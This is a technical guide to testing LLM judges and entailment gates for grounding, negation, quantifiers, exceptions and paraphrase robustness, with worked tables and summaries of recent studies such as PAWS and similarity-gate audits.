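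Swapping the evidence is a harder test than deleting it, because the text then conflicts with what the judge learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges whether an answer matched a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one that the judges were still supposed to follow. The table shows results on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. Half the answers matched the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

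| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's belief, which suggests that prior knowledge caused it. Larger models were not consistently better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. GPT-5 largely avoided the problem, but developers have to test whether their own judge does.

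Some judges change their verdicts when the evidence is altered. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) changed key details in the most relevant sentences of fact-checking articles. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 80% of the English claims as refuted before the edits, but only 17% after the heavier ones. Shah counts this drop as a failure because a fact-checker should resist misleading evidence, but a judge that has to report what a source supports should follow the edit. The score does not show whether the model followed the new details or just became less certain, because any verdict other than "refuted" counted as wrong.

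A judge can also follow a label in its prompt and neglect the texts. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer documents had replaced. Given only the two documents, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a line from an incomplete register, which wrongly listed the old document as in force, it caught 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to 1. A warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches for both models but brought back false alarms.

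### A test in three runs

A developer can combine these methods into one test of any judge. It starts with a normal run on labelled claims from the pipeline, followed by three more runs in which only the premise changes:

1. **Remove the premise.** The gate should now reject every claim, because nothing supports it.
2. **Substitute an unrelated premise** from another item. The gate should again reject everything.
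3. **Edit the premise to reverse the answer.** If the leaflet says that a clinic opens at eight and the claim agrees, change the leaflet to nine. If the claim lacks support, add the missing fact to the leaflet. Every correct verdict now flips.

The second run is necessary because a blank premise is an unusual input. In the noun-deletion experiment, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the damaged items in several datasets. A judge might likewise reject every blank premise but still rely on clues in the hypothesis when the premise contains text. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gave RoBERTa premises that contained no useful information, and the model's accuracy was still 23.3 points higher on hypotheses with clues than on those without.

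The developer should leave out test claims that need no evidence, such as "three is less than five", and include well-known facts that the source doesn't mention. Some of the unrelated premises should be on the same subject as the claim, because otherwise the judge can reject them by topic alone. A person should check each edited premise, since another sentence in it may still give the old answer.

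Suppose the developer tests three judges on 200 claims, 100 that the original premises support and 100 that they don't. Each cell shows how many supported claims the judge accepts, then how many unsupported ones.

| Premise | Correct | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| Removed | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 82 / 12 | 2 / 1 |
| Unrelated | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 80 / 11 | 4 / 2 |
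| Edited | 0 / 100 | 9 / 88 | 78 / 14 | 70 / 85 |

P, Q and R are each right 90% of the time on the original premises. On the edited premises, P is right 89.5% of the time, Q 18% and R 57.5%.

Judge P's verdicts depend on the premise. It still makes ordinary errors, and its error rates on normal items are a fair guide to its behaviour.

Judge Q decides from the claim alone, so it should not be used to check claims against a source. To find out why, the developer can replace the names in the claims with invented ones and repeat the run without premises. If Q now rejects most claims, it was relying on prior knowledge. If it still accepts the same ones, it is probably responding to their wording.

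Judge R needs a premise on the right subject but does not check the details, which is the shortcut that HANS exposes. It looks as good as P in the first two changed runs. The flaw shows only in the run with edited sources, where R accepts 70 of 100 claims that the source now contradicts. A developer who skipped the editing, which takes the most work, would probably choose R as readily as P.

A sample of this size finds large faults but can miss small ones. Even if a judge accepted none of the 200 claims shown without a premise, its true acceptance rate for such claims could be as high as about 1.5%.

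### Can a judge use a clue and still reason correctly?

A judge that does well without the premise may still be able to use one. The eight models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested relied on clues when nouns were missing, but they scored between 93% and 98% on intact items without the known clues, so they could evidently draw the inference without them. Some clues are also part of the reasoning. Gururangan and colleagues note that a classifier might not learn that a dog is an animal if it never saw items with that connection in training.

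This is a good reason not to reject a judge because of a hypothesis-only score. It matters less for the edited premises, where the clue and the evidence support opposite verdicts. A judge may be influenced by a clue and still be safe to use in this respect, as long as its verdict changes when the source does. If the verdict stays the same, the clue has overridden the source.

The same test separates useful background knowledge from the harmful kind. A judge needs the fact that Lyon is in France to accept "The company is based in France" from a source that places the company in Lyon. If the developer changes Lyon to Geneva, the judge needs the fact that Geneva is not in France to reject the claim. A judge that accepts the claim both times because it learned in training that the company is French is using background knowledge in place of the source.

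## Testing negation, quantifiers and other words that reverse meaning

Adding or removing "not", "only" or "every" can distort a source as much as changing Lyon to Geneva, even when all the names and numbers stay the same. "Staff may share patient records" and "Staff may not share patient records" differ by one word, so a judge that relies on shared wording will score them as almost identical.

Exceptions are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital's rule is "Never share patient records" and a model restates it as "Share patient records only with consent". Anyone who never shares records also never shares them without consent, so on a strict reading the original entails the restatement, and a one-way judge can correctly accept it. But most readers will take the restatement as permission to share records once the patient agrees. A two-way test catches the change because the restatement does not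 entail the original.

### How "some", "no" and "every" set the direction

"A small dog barked" entails "A dog barked", because every small dog is a dog. The word "no" reverses the direction of entailment. "No dog barked" entails "No small dog barked", but "No small dog barked" doesn't entail "No dog barked", because a large dog may have barked.

Linguists call this property *monotonicity*. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the term there with a broader one never makes a true sentence false, and downward monotone if replacing it with a narrower one never does. Suppose everything in category A is also in category B (A ⊆ B), and let f be the rest of the sentence. Then f(A) entails f(B) if f is upward monotone, and f(B) entails f(A) if f is downward monotone.

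A sentence with "every" stays true when its noun gets narrower or its verb phrase gets broader, so "Every dog barked loudly" entails both "Every small dog barked loudly" and "Every dog barked". "Not all" negates "every", which reverses both directions, so the noun can get broader and the verb phrase narrower. With "most", as Choi points out, neither narrowing nor broadening the noun guarantees an entailment.

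A developer can generate test pairs from this table by substituting terms from the pipeline's own documents. It assumes that all nurses are employees.

| Premise | Safe change to the noun | Safe change to the verb phrase | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some nurses saw the file | broader | broader | Some employees saw the file | Some night nurses saw the file |
| No nurses saw the file | narrower | narrower | No night nurses saw the file | No employees saw the file |
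| Every nurse saw the file | narrower | broader | Every night nurse saw the file | Every employee saw the file |
| Not all nurses saw the file | broader | narrower | Not all employees saw the file | Not all night nurses saw the file |
| At most two nurses saw the file | narrower | narrower | At most two night nurses saw the file | At most two employees saw the file |
| Most nurses saw the file | neither | broader | Some nurses saw the file | Most night nurses saw the file |

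"Night nurses" appears in both of the last two columns, so a judge cannot pass by learning that the narrower term is always right or always wrong.

Two downward words in a sentence cancel out. "No visitor without a red badge may enter" entails "No visitor without a badge may enter", because "without" and "no" each reverse the direction. Downward positions also occur where there is no obvious negation, such as after "if". "If a nurse opens the file, log it" entails "If a night nurse opens the file, log it". *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) cites earlier work that found such positions surprisingly widespread, including in superlatives.

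Adding a phrase also makes a term narrower. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) gives "person with a red hat" as a narrower version of "person". The study used such substitutions to rebalance a test set in which 559 items had the answer "yes", 85 had "no" and 104 had "unknown". A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 75% on that set. The researchers kept only new items that sounded natural, which is a sensible rule for any generated test.

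### Sentences with more than one reading

Some sentences have no single correct entailment verdict because they can be read in more than one way. "A child climbed every tree", an example in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025), can mean that one child climbed them all or that every tree was climbed, possibly by different children. Only the first reading entails "One child climbed all the trees".

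Safety rules can have the same problem. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) discusses a rule that every rover can guarantee never to enter a hazardous area. This could mean that each rover can avoid some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each, or that there is one particular area they can all avoid. An engineer who wrote this rule probably meant that no rover enters *any* hazardous area, which is stronger because both other readings allow a rover to avoid one crater and drive into another.

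Single words can be ambiguous too. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that "Some cookies were eaten" is literally true even if all of them were, although listeners usually infer that a few are left. Linguists also disagree about the logic of "only" and "many". Developers should leave such items out of a test of whether the judge handles "not" and "every" correctly. They should decide separately what the gate should do with these items, using labels from several people.

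### Why similarity scores miss reversals

Gates that compare embeddings have the most trouble with small words such as "no". In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 when they differed only in that one has "may" and the other has "may very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

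Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a gate of this type in a working system. The gate was supposed to stop rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, by blocking any whose similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It stopped none of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One of these, which replaced "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, had a similarity of 0.96. The gate also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so it had no effect.

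Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing nearly all the words. He measured overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with its original, compared with 0.06 for the typical full restatement, so a similarity gate will tend to rate the reversal as closer. The worst results came from changing quantities and from weakening "must" to "should". In one of the two test sets, every instruction weakened this way scored closer to its original than every faithful rewrite did.

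Embeddings do carry some information about reversals. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improved an encoder's results on negation benchmarks by training it on synthetic examples. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of nine embedding set-ups told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. But this advantage largely disappeared across texts with every degree of overlap, which a gate with one fixed cut-off has to handle.

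Replacing the embeddings with an NLI classifier did not clearly help. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on one test set and 0.53 on another that was written in a separate session. The second set had only 40 items, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. Even so, a developer who tested only on the first set would have been far too confident in the classifier.

### What happens when the question contains "not"

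Researchers have tested these words since at least the 1990s, when the FraCaS test suite included a separate category for quantifiers (*Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, 2025). *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) lists several later sets, including MED (2019) for monotonicity, MoNLI (2020) for negation combined with broader and narrower words, and NaN-NLI (2022) and ScoNe-NLI (2023) for negation and its scope. The NLI models of the time often failed when the wording or scope of a negation changed. Ordinary NLI data had few negations, and some of those were annotation artifacts that revealed the label "contradiction".

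Newer models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a reasonable answer. For each question a model had originally answered correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version.

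| Model | Same answer despite the negation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |

When a model changed its answer, the new one was usually of the right type, such as another city. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

These percentages are not error rates for a judge, because answering the negated question requires a model to produce a city other than Madrid. A judge receives both texts and only has to detect that "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" conflicts with a source in which Madrid is the capital. The finding matters more for how developers word their instructions, because a prompt may contain a negated question, such as "Is this claim not supported?"

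In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words like "must", "probably" and "might", turning off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Some questions asked "Is it incorrect that...?" and others asked "Is it not correct that...?" about the same conclusion. Accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and 33.6% with "not correct". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

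Part of this gap may arise because judges respond reasonably to ambiguous English. Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85% with that wording. Average accuracy was even worse for "Does it not follow that...?", at 29%, compared with 68% for "Does it follow that...?". A developer can avoid the problem by asking the judge a plain, positive question.

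An inference from "probably" to "might" is valid, but the reverse is not.

| Model | Valid inference, plain question | Invalid inference, plain question | Valid inference, negated question | Invalid inference, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 76% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% | 16% | 88% |

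The plain questions are the closest to a gate's task. Gemma 4 handled them almost perfectly, while Sonnet accepted 35% of the invalid inferences. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost everything and still had an overall accuracy of 55%. To detect such models, Hasan and colleagues calculate a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where "yes" is right and on questions where "no" is right. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. Using plain questions alone raised that number to 10, so careful wording does not make a weak judge reliable.

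In a related study of opinions, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in a moral dilemma "should" or "should not" take a particular action. Four small models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not", because they often disagreed with both statements. Most commercial models were steadier. Human coders found that the agree-or-disagree format exaggerated endorsement. Elkins and Chun also caution that they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

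### Better results when models judge pairs

Models look much more capable when they compare two statements. Doan and colleagues gave seven open models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim about the same event or a different one. The models had to say whether the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect when both sentences described the same event, whichever of them contained "not". It also scored 98.9% when the prompt contained two irrelevant assumptions.

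Three of the seven models scored above 85% on every test, but the other four were right less than 60% of the time when the events did not match. This is a serious weakness in a judge, because "John did not visit PlaceA" implies nothing about whether he visited PlaceB.

An earlier study also found that strong models can cope with negation. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on inferences from general statements that have exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Models with overall scores above 90% generally did well on the patterns that contained negation, but there were exceptions, including versions of GPT-4o that did no better than chance on some of them. Weaker models varied widely, with no consistent sign that negation was the cause.

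The same models did worse when the quantifier was missing. "Cats are cute" allows for an ugly cat, so it does not strictly follow that a particular cat, Chuck, is cute. The models answered "yes" about 75% of the time on average when asked whether such conclusions followed deductively, and equally often when the premise began with "All cats". A strict gate should not accept "Maria can open the archive" from "Employees can open the archive", even if Maria is an employee, but a judge that reads the premise as "all employees" will accept it.

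*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar problem with "the". If three of five patients improved, "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" both misdescribe the group, and linguists treat both as neither true nor false. Seven open models with seven to nine billion parameters called the negated sentence false in 84% of cases, and no model answered "neither" to both sentences in more than 15% of scenarios. The same models got at least 96% of items right when the sentences were like "All the patients improved", which is false here, and "Not all the patients improved", which is true.

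Most of these errors are harmless in a source check, because "false" and "neither" both block the claim. The harmful error is labeling one of the sentences true. Yi-1.5 labeled "The patients improved" true in 39% of the mixed scenarios, and Mistral labeled "The patients didn't improve" true in 28%. Explaining the rule in the prompt had mixed effects on the three-way labels, but it reduced these false accepts to 10% for Yi-1.5 and 23% for Mistral.

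### How models process "not"

Studies of models' internal computations help explain why a model can register a negation and still answer wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without the negation. The models preferred the right word to the wrong one in 92% to 97% of the positive prompts, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Still, adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction at least 95% of the time.

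Zhou and colleagues traced the computation through the layers of two of these models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

1. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates.
2. Middle layers build a representation of the negated idea. For "not gas", this representation favours words such as "solid".
3. Later layers contain attention components, which move information between words, that favour common associations. After "amphibian" they promote "frog", even though the prompt rules it out.

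Blocking attention from a chosen layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. The researchers chose the best layer after trying them all, so these results are somewhat optimistic. About a third of the answers were still wrong, which suggests that the shortcut is only part of the problem.

In Yoon and colleagues' account, by contrast, the model weakens its original answer and promotes a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capitals, without identifying which answer to exclude. This method fails if the original answer is too strong or is itself the default. In Gemma 3 12B, one component's attention to the words that point to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated that answer.

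The two studies differ on whether models handle negation mainly by building the negated idea or by suppressing the original one. Both found that in many failures the model did correct for the negation, but too weakly to change its answer. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to make larger corrections when it was more confident. On the benchmarks it had not trained on, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability.

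Doan and colleagues studied a task closer to a gate's. They propose that a model combines three values:

r = m × p₁ × p₂.

Here m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The polarities p₁ and p₂ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "cannot be determined". Two negated sentences about the same event give (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the claim is true.

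To test this, the researchers found a part of the model's internal state that seemed to hold one of these values. They replaced it with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the verdict changed as the formula predicts. In Qwen3-8B, the verdict changed as predicted at least 88% of the time for the claim's polarity and 70% for the assumption's, even on the hardest of several controls. This is good evidence that the model uses something like the formula on simple sentences. The formula doesn't cover quantifiers, and the representations transferred only partly to examples from MultiNLI.

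### Modal words and exceptions

Words like "must" and "probably" can be ranked by strength, and a claim usually entails weaker versions of itself but not stronger ones. Exceptions limit when a rule applies. Each row below gives one premise and two hypotheses that a judge should tell apart.

| Premise | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The backup probably failed | The backup might have failed | The backup certainly failed |
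| Nurses should sign the log | Nurses may sign the log | Nurses must sign the log |
| Share the file only with consent | Do not share the file without consent | Share the file whenever there is consent |
| Delete the file unless the client objects | Delete the file if the client does not object | Delete the file even if the client objects |

"If" and "only if" are easy to confuse. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this invalid inference: anyone who wants to drive must have a licence, this person does not want to drive, so this person needs no licence. The conclusion does not follow, although it sounds right, because the rule covers only people who want to drive.

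Rules with exceptions to exceptions are harder. For example, visitors need an escort unless they have a badge, but an expired badge does not count. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on 225 scenarios with rules about immigration, insurance and spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of 68 spacecraft scenarios. When they ran the seven failures ten times each, the model was wrong all 70 times, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

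All seven errors were false rejects. A prompt with extra instructions about exemptions reduced them to four but produced 20 false accepts, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. For most safety gates, the added false accepts would outweigh the reduction in false rejects. By April, the model offered under the same name correctly answered most of the scenarios it had failed, although no change had been announced. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine that competes with language models, but their results also show that a measured weakness can disappear quickly. It could presumably return without notice too, so developers who use a hosted judge should rerun these tests regularly.

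One way to test exceptions is to keep the text fixed and change the rule. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that enforce written policies, starts with basic rules and adds exceptions and conditions that change the verdict on the same conversation. The added rules must avoid subjective words such as "reasonable", so that two annotators would reach the same verdict.

Automatically generated exceptions need a human check. *LOGicalThought* (2025) has a language model take a contradicted claim, add an "unless" clause that the evidence doesn't mention, and label the result "not mentioned". But if a source forbids contractors from ever copying files, the claim "Contractors may copy files unless the client objects" still contradicts it. A judge that learned to label such claims "not mentioned" could let this one through a filter that stops only contradictions.

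### Scoring minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two test items that differ in one small respect that changes the correct verdict. For example, the premise "No nurses saw the file" entails "No night nurses saw the file" but not "No employees saw the file". The judge should accept the first hypothesis and reject the second, and it passes the pair only if both verdicts are right. A judge that ignores the difference gets exactly half of the items right but passes no pairs. Random guessing also gets half of the items right, but it passes a quarter of the pairs.

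Gemma 2, the best of the models that Nakshbandi and colleagues tested, averaged about 88% accuracy across the eight types of item with "the", "all" and "not all". That average hides a large gap in the mixed groups, where the model was right on 84% of the sentences like "The patients improved" but 21% of those like "The patients didn't improve". It got both kinds of sentence right in only 15% of scenarios.

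Some studies report accuracy for each member of a pair but not the pair score. If the two accuracies are a and b, the pair score must lie between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Llama 3.1 scored 95.2% on the positive prompts from Zhou and colleagues and 50.5% on the negated ones. The average is 73%, but the pair score must lie between 45.7% and 50.5%.

To build the test, a developer can take premises from the pipeline and write one hypothesis that follows and one that does not, using the tables above. Four precautions make the results more reliable:

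- **Negation on both sides.** The word "not" should appear about equally often in hypotheses the judge should accept and in those it should reject. Otherwise, a judge can pass by treating every negation as a contradiction.
- **Unrelated events.** Some negated hypotheses should concern a different event from the premise, because several of the models in Doan and colleagues' study failed on these.
- **A second author.** Someone who has not seen the first set should write some of the pairs, since Frias's NLI classifier did well on one set and poorly on the other.
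- **The real prompt.** The judge should receive the same instructions and question wording as in the running system.

Suppose a test set has 1,800 ordinary items and 100 minimal pairs, for a total of 2,000 items. Judges G and H are both right on 95% of the ordinary items. Their results on the pairs are:

| Result on the pair | Judge G | Judge H |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 60 | 60 |
| Accepts both hypotheses | 38 | 3 |
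| Rejects both hypotheses | 2 | 37 |
| Both verdicts wrong | 0 | 0 |

Each judge is right on 160 of the 200 paired items, or 80%, and on 93.5% of the whole test set. Pair scoring lowers both judges to 60%, which shows that they often miss the word that reverses the meaning. As the other rows show, G accepts 38 of the 100 hypotheses it should stop, while H accepts only 3 but rejects 37 that it should let through. H is clearly safer for a gate that checks medical instructions, although the two judges have the same accuracy and pair score.

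The developer should keep these counts separately for each type of word. A test that covered only "not" would have missed the similarity gate's worst weakness in Frias's audit, where the gate's AUROC was about 0.43 to 0.44 for negation but no higher than 0.13 for changing "must" to "should".

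## Testing with deceptive wording and changes of style

Reordering the words in a sentence can change its meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words, so a judge that relies on shared wording will treat them as equivalent. The same judge will tend to reject "Planes that leave New York and land in Florida", which means the same as the first phrase but shares only the place names with it.

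The first mistake is a false accept and the second is a false reject. A test needs all four kinds of pair in this table to measure both. Each cell contains a text to compare with "Flights from New York to Florida".

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | Flights to Florida from New York | Planes that leave New York and land in Florida |
| **Different meaning** | Flights from Florida to New York | Trains that connect Boston with Maine |

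A test that leaves out two of the four kinds of pair can give almost any result. If it has only agreements that keep the wording and reversals that change it, a program that counts shared words will look perfect. Frias tested embedding models on the other two kinds, reversals that kept the wording and agreements that changed it. In 13 of 18 comparisons the AUROC was exactly zero, because every reversal scored closer to the original than every agreement did. On a set with all four kinds, the same models scored between 0.44 and 0.82, but these figures are rough because there were only ten pairs of each kind.

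Ready-made software components may never have been tested on pairs of texts that share their wording but call for different decisions. Frias found no such pairs in the test suites of four components. One of them, an answer grader from the toolkit LlamaIndex, accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers in his own test at its default setting, depending on the embedding model.

### Same words, different meaning

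*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a large test for false accepts. Quora Question Pairs, the standard training set at the time, had 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 pairs used the same words in both questions. About 80% of those were paraphrases, so a classifier could do well by assuming that questions with the same words had the same meaning.

Most of the pairs with different meanings came from *word swapping*:

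1. A program labels the words and phrases in a sentence by type, such as adjective, person or place.
2. It rearranges them so that each position still holds a word of the right type. New York and Florida are both places, so they can trade positions.
3. A language model scores how natural each new sentence is. The program keeps the best one if it is about as natural as the original.

This turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" If PAWS contained only such pairs, a classifier could pass by rejecting every pair with high word overlap. Zhang and colleagues therefore added *back-translation*, in which a program translates a sentence into German and back into English. This usually keeps the meaning but moves or replaces a few words. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" becomes "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

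Five people judged whether each sentence pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed, so PAWS provides little evidence about wording that readers interpret differently. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs.

They then trained six classifiers on ordinary Quora pairs and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS. All six scored below 40%. The last column gives the accuracy of four of them after further training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs.

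| Classifier | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only about 31% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a classifier that accepted every pair would score about 31%. BERT scored 33.5%, so it probably accepted nearly every pair, which is the worst behaviour for a gate. After extra training, it scored 85%. This is a real improvement, but less impressive than the jump from 33.5% suggests, because rejecting every pair would score about 69%. The extra training did not lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

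The benefit of training on PAWS depended partly on the source of the text. Zhang and colleagues scored DIIN by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all cut-offs. DIIN scored 46.0 on Wikipedia pairs without PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora part of PAWS and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia part. A developer who trains a judge on public PAWS pairs should still test it on swapped sentences from the pipeline's own documents.

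### Different words, same meaning

The *Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* looks for false rejects. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, asked crowdworkers to restate a sentence in a form as different from the original as possible. They paid, in dollars,

reward = m / (1 + e^(5s))².

Here m is 1 if an NLI classifier finds entailment in both directions and 0 otherwise, and s is BLEURT, an automatic similarity score that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. An accepted paraphrase earns less than a cent if its similarity is 0.5, 25 cents if it is 0, and 99 cents if it is −1. "So is it okay if we please go?" has a similarity of −0.06 to "So, can we please get out of here?", so it earns about 34 cents.

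The task was hard even for people. Only 53% of their 5,007 attempts passed the entailment check and had a low enough similarity. A RoBERTa classifier trained on paraphrases from Twitter did poorly on the resulting pairs, with a correlation of 0.222 between its verdicts and the labels, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training on pairs written by crowdworkers and a language model raised the correlation to as much as 0.525 on held-out pairs.

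These scores have a serious weakness, because the labels came from the NLI classifier, not people. The classifier treated "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, and it treated two sentences about a magistrate in Fort Lauderdale as different when one added "Florida". The scores therefore measure agreement with another fallible judge. Crowdworkers could also check the reward and revise a sentence before submitting it, so some may have found the classifier's mistakes instead of genuine paraphrases. A developer who borrows the method should have people confirm every label.

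### Reducing one error can increase the other

Training a judge not to rely on shared wording does not necessarily make it better at judging meaning. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) compares XLM-R, a small multilingual classifier trained on PAWS, with Llama 3 8B, a general model prompted in three ways. The first column below covers PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in seven languages. The second covers pairs that people rated no higher than 3 out of 5 for similarity, and the third covers simple paraphrases from a linguistic manual.

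| Judge | Errors on PAWS-X | Different pairs accepted | Simple paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained on PAWS | 15.2% | 46.6% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3, asked for "paraphrases" | 44.7% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3, asked for "semantically equivalent" | 40.7% | 2.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3, asked for "expressing the same content" | 38.1% | 3.5% | 35.3% |

XLM-R did best on PAWS-X but accepted almost half of the pairs that people rated as different. A developer who chose a judge by its PAWS-X score would have picked the one most likely to accept an obviously changed text.

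Llama 3's error rate on PAWS-X was close to 44%, the rate a judge would get by always answering "no". With all three prompts, it also rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl". When Michail and colleagues added four PAWS examples to the third prompt, its error rate on PAWS-X fell from 38% to 33%, but the share of simple paraphrases it rejected rose from 35% to 51%.

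Replacing a quarter of the hard non-paraphrases in the training data with easy, random pairs lowered XLM-R's average error across the whole benchmark from 27.5% to 26.3%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%.

Llama 3 8B dates from 2024, and most later results are for small or specialised models. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), a BERT classifier trained in English was right on 93.6% of the English PAWS-X pairs but averaged 66.4% in the six other languages. In Chinese it scored 52.9%, less than it would have scored by rejecting every pair. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) describes a similarity measure that uses Qwen2.5-32B to answer questions about the texts. The measure scored a true paraphrase above a pair with a changed meaning 87.5% of the time in English and 79.0% in Korean, compared with 50% by chance.

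Newer embedding models have overcome part of the problem. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether models place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded sentence with another meaning. Two recent embedding models were almost perfect when the similarly worded sentence named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. The test measured only ranking, so even when a model ranks the paraphrase first, both sentences could still score high enough to pass a gate with a fixed cut-off.

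Prompted language models seem less dependent on shared words than embeddings are. An appendix to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) lists cases where the two disagreed most. For "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi", a language model gave 5 and the embeddings gave 2.73. For "Mass gatherings" and "Mass", the language model gave 1 and the embeddings gave 3.03. These extreme cases do not show how often either method is right. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that shared words alone could also raise language models' ratings of a passage's relevance to a search query, even when the passage did not answer the query.

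It is still unclear how the largest current models would score as plain yes-or-no judges on PAWS or the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task. Both datasets have been public for years, so a high score might also reflect pairs the model saw in training. Testing on new pairs from the pipeline avoids that problem.

### When only the style changes

A text can also change style, for example from a list to a story, and keep its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how such changes affect four harm judges, models that read a response and decide whether it is harmful. These judges do not compare two texts, but the test relies on sameness of meaning, because a rewrite that is exactly as harmful as the original should get the same verdict.

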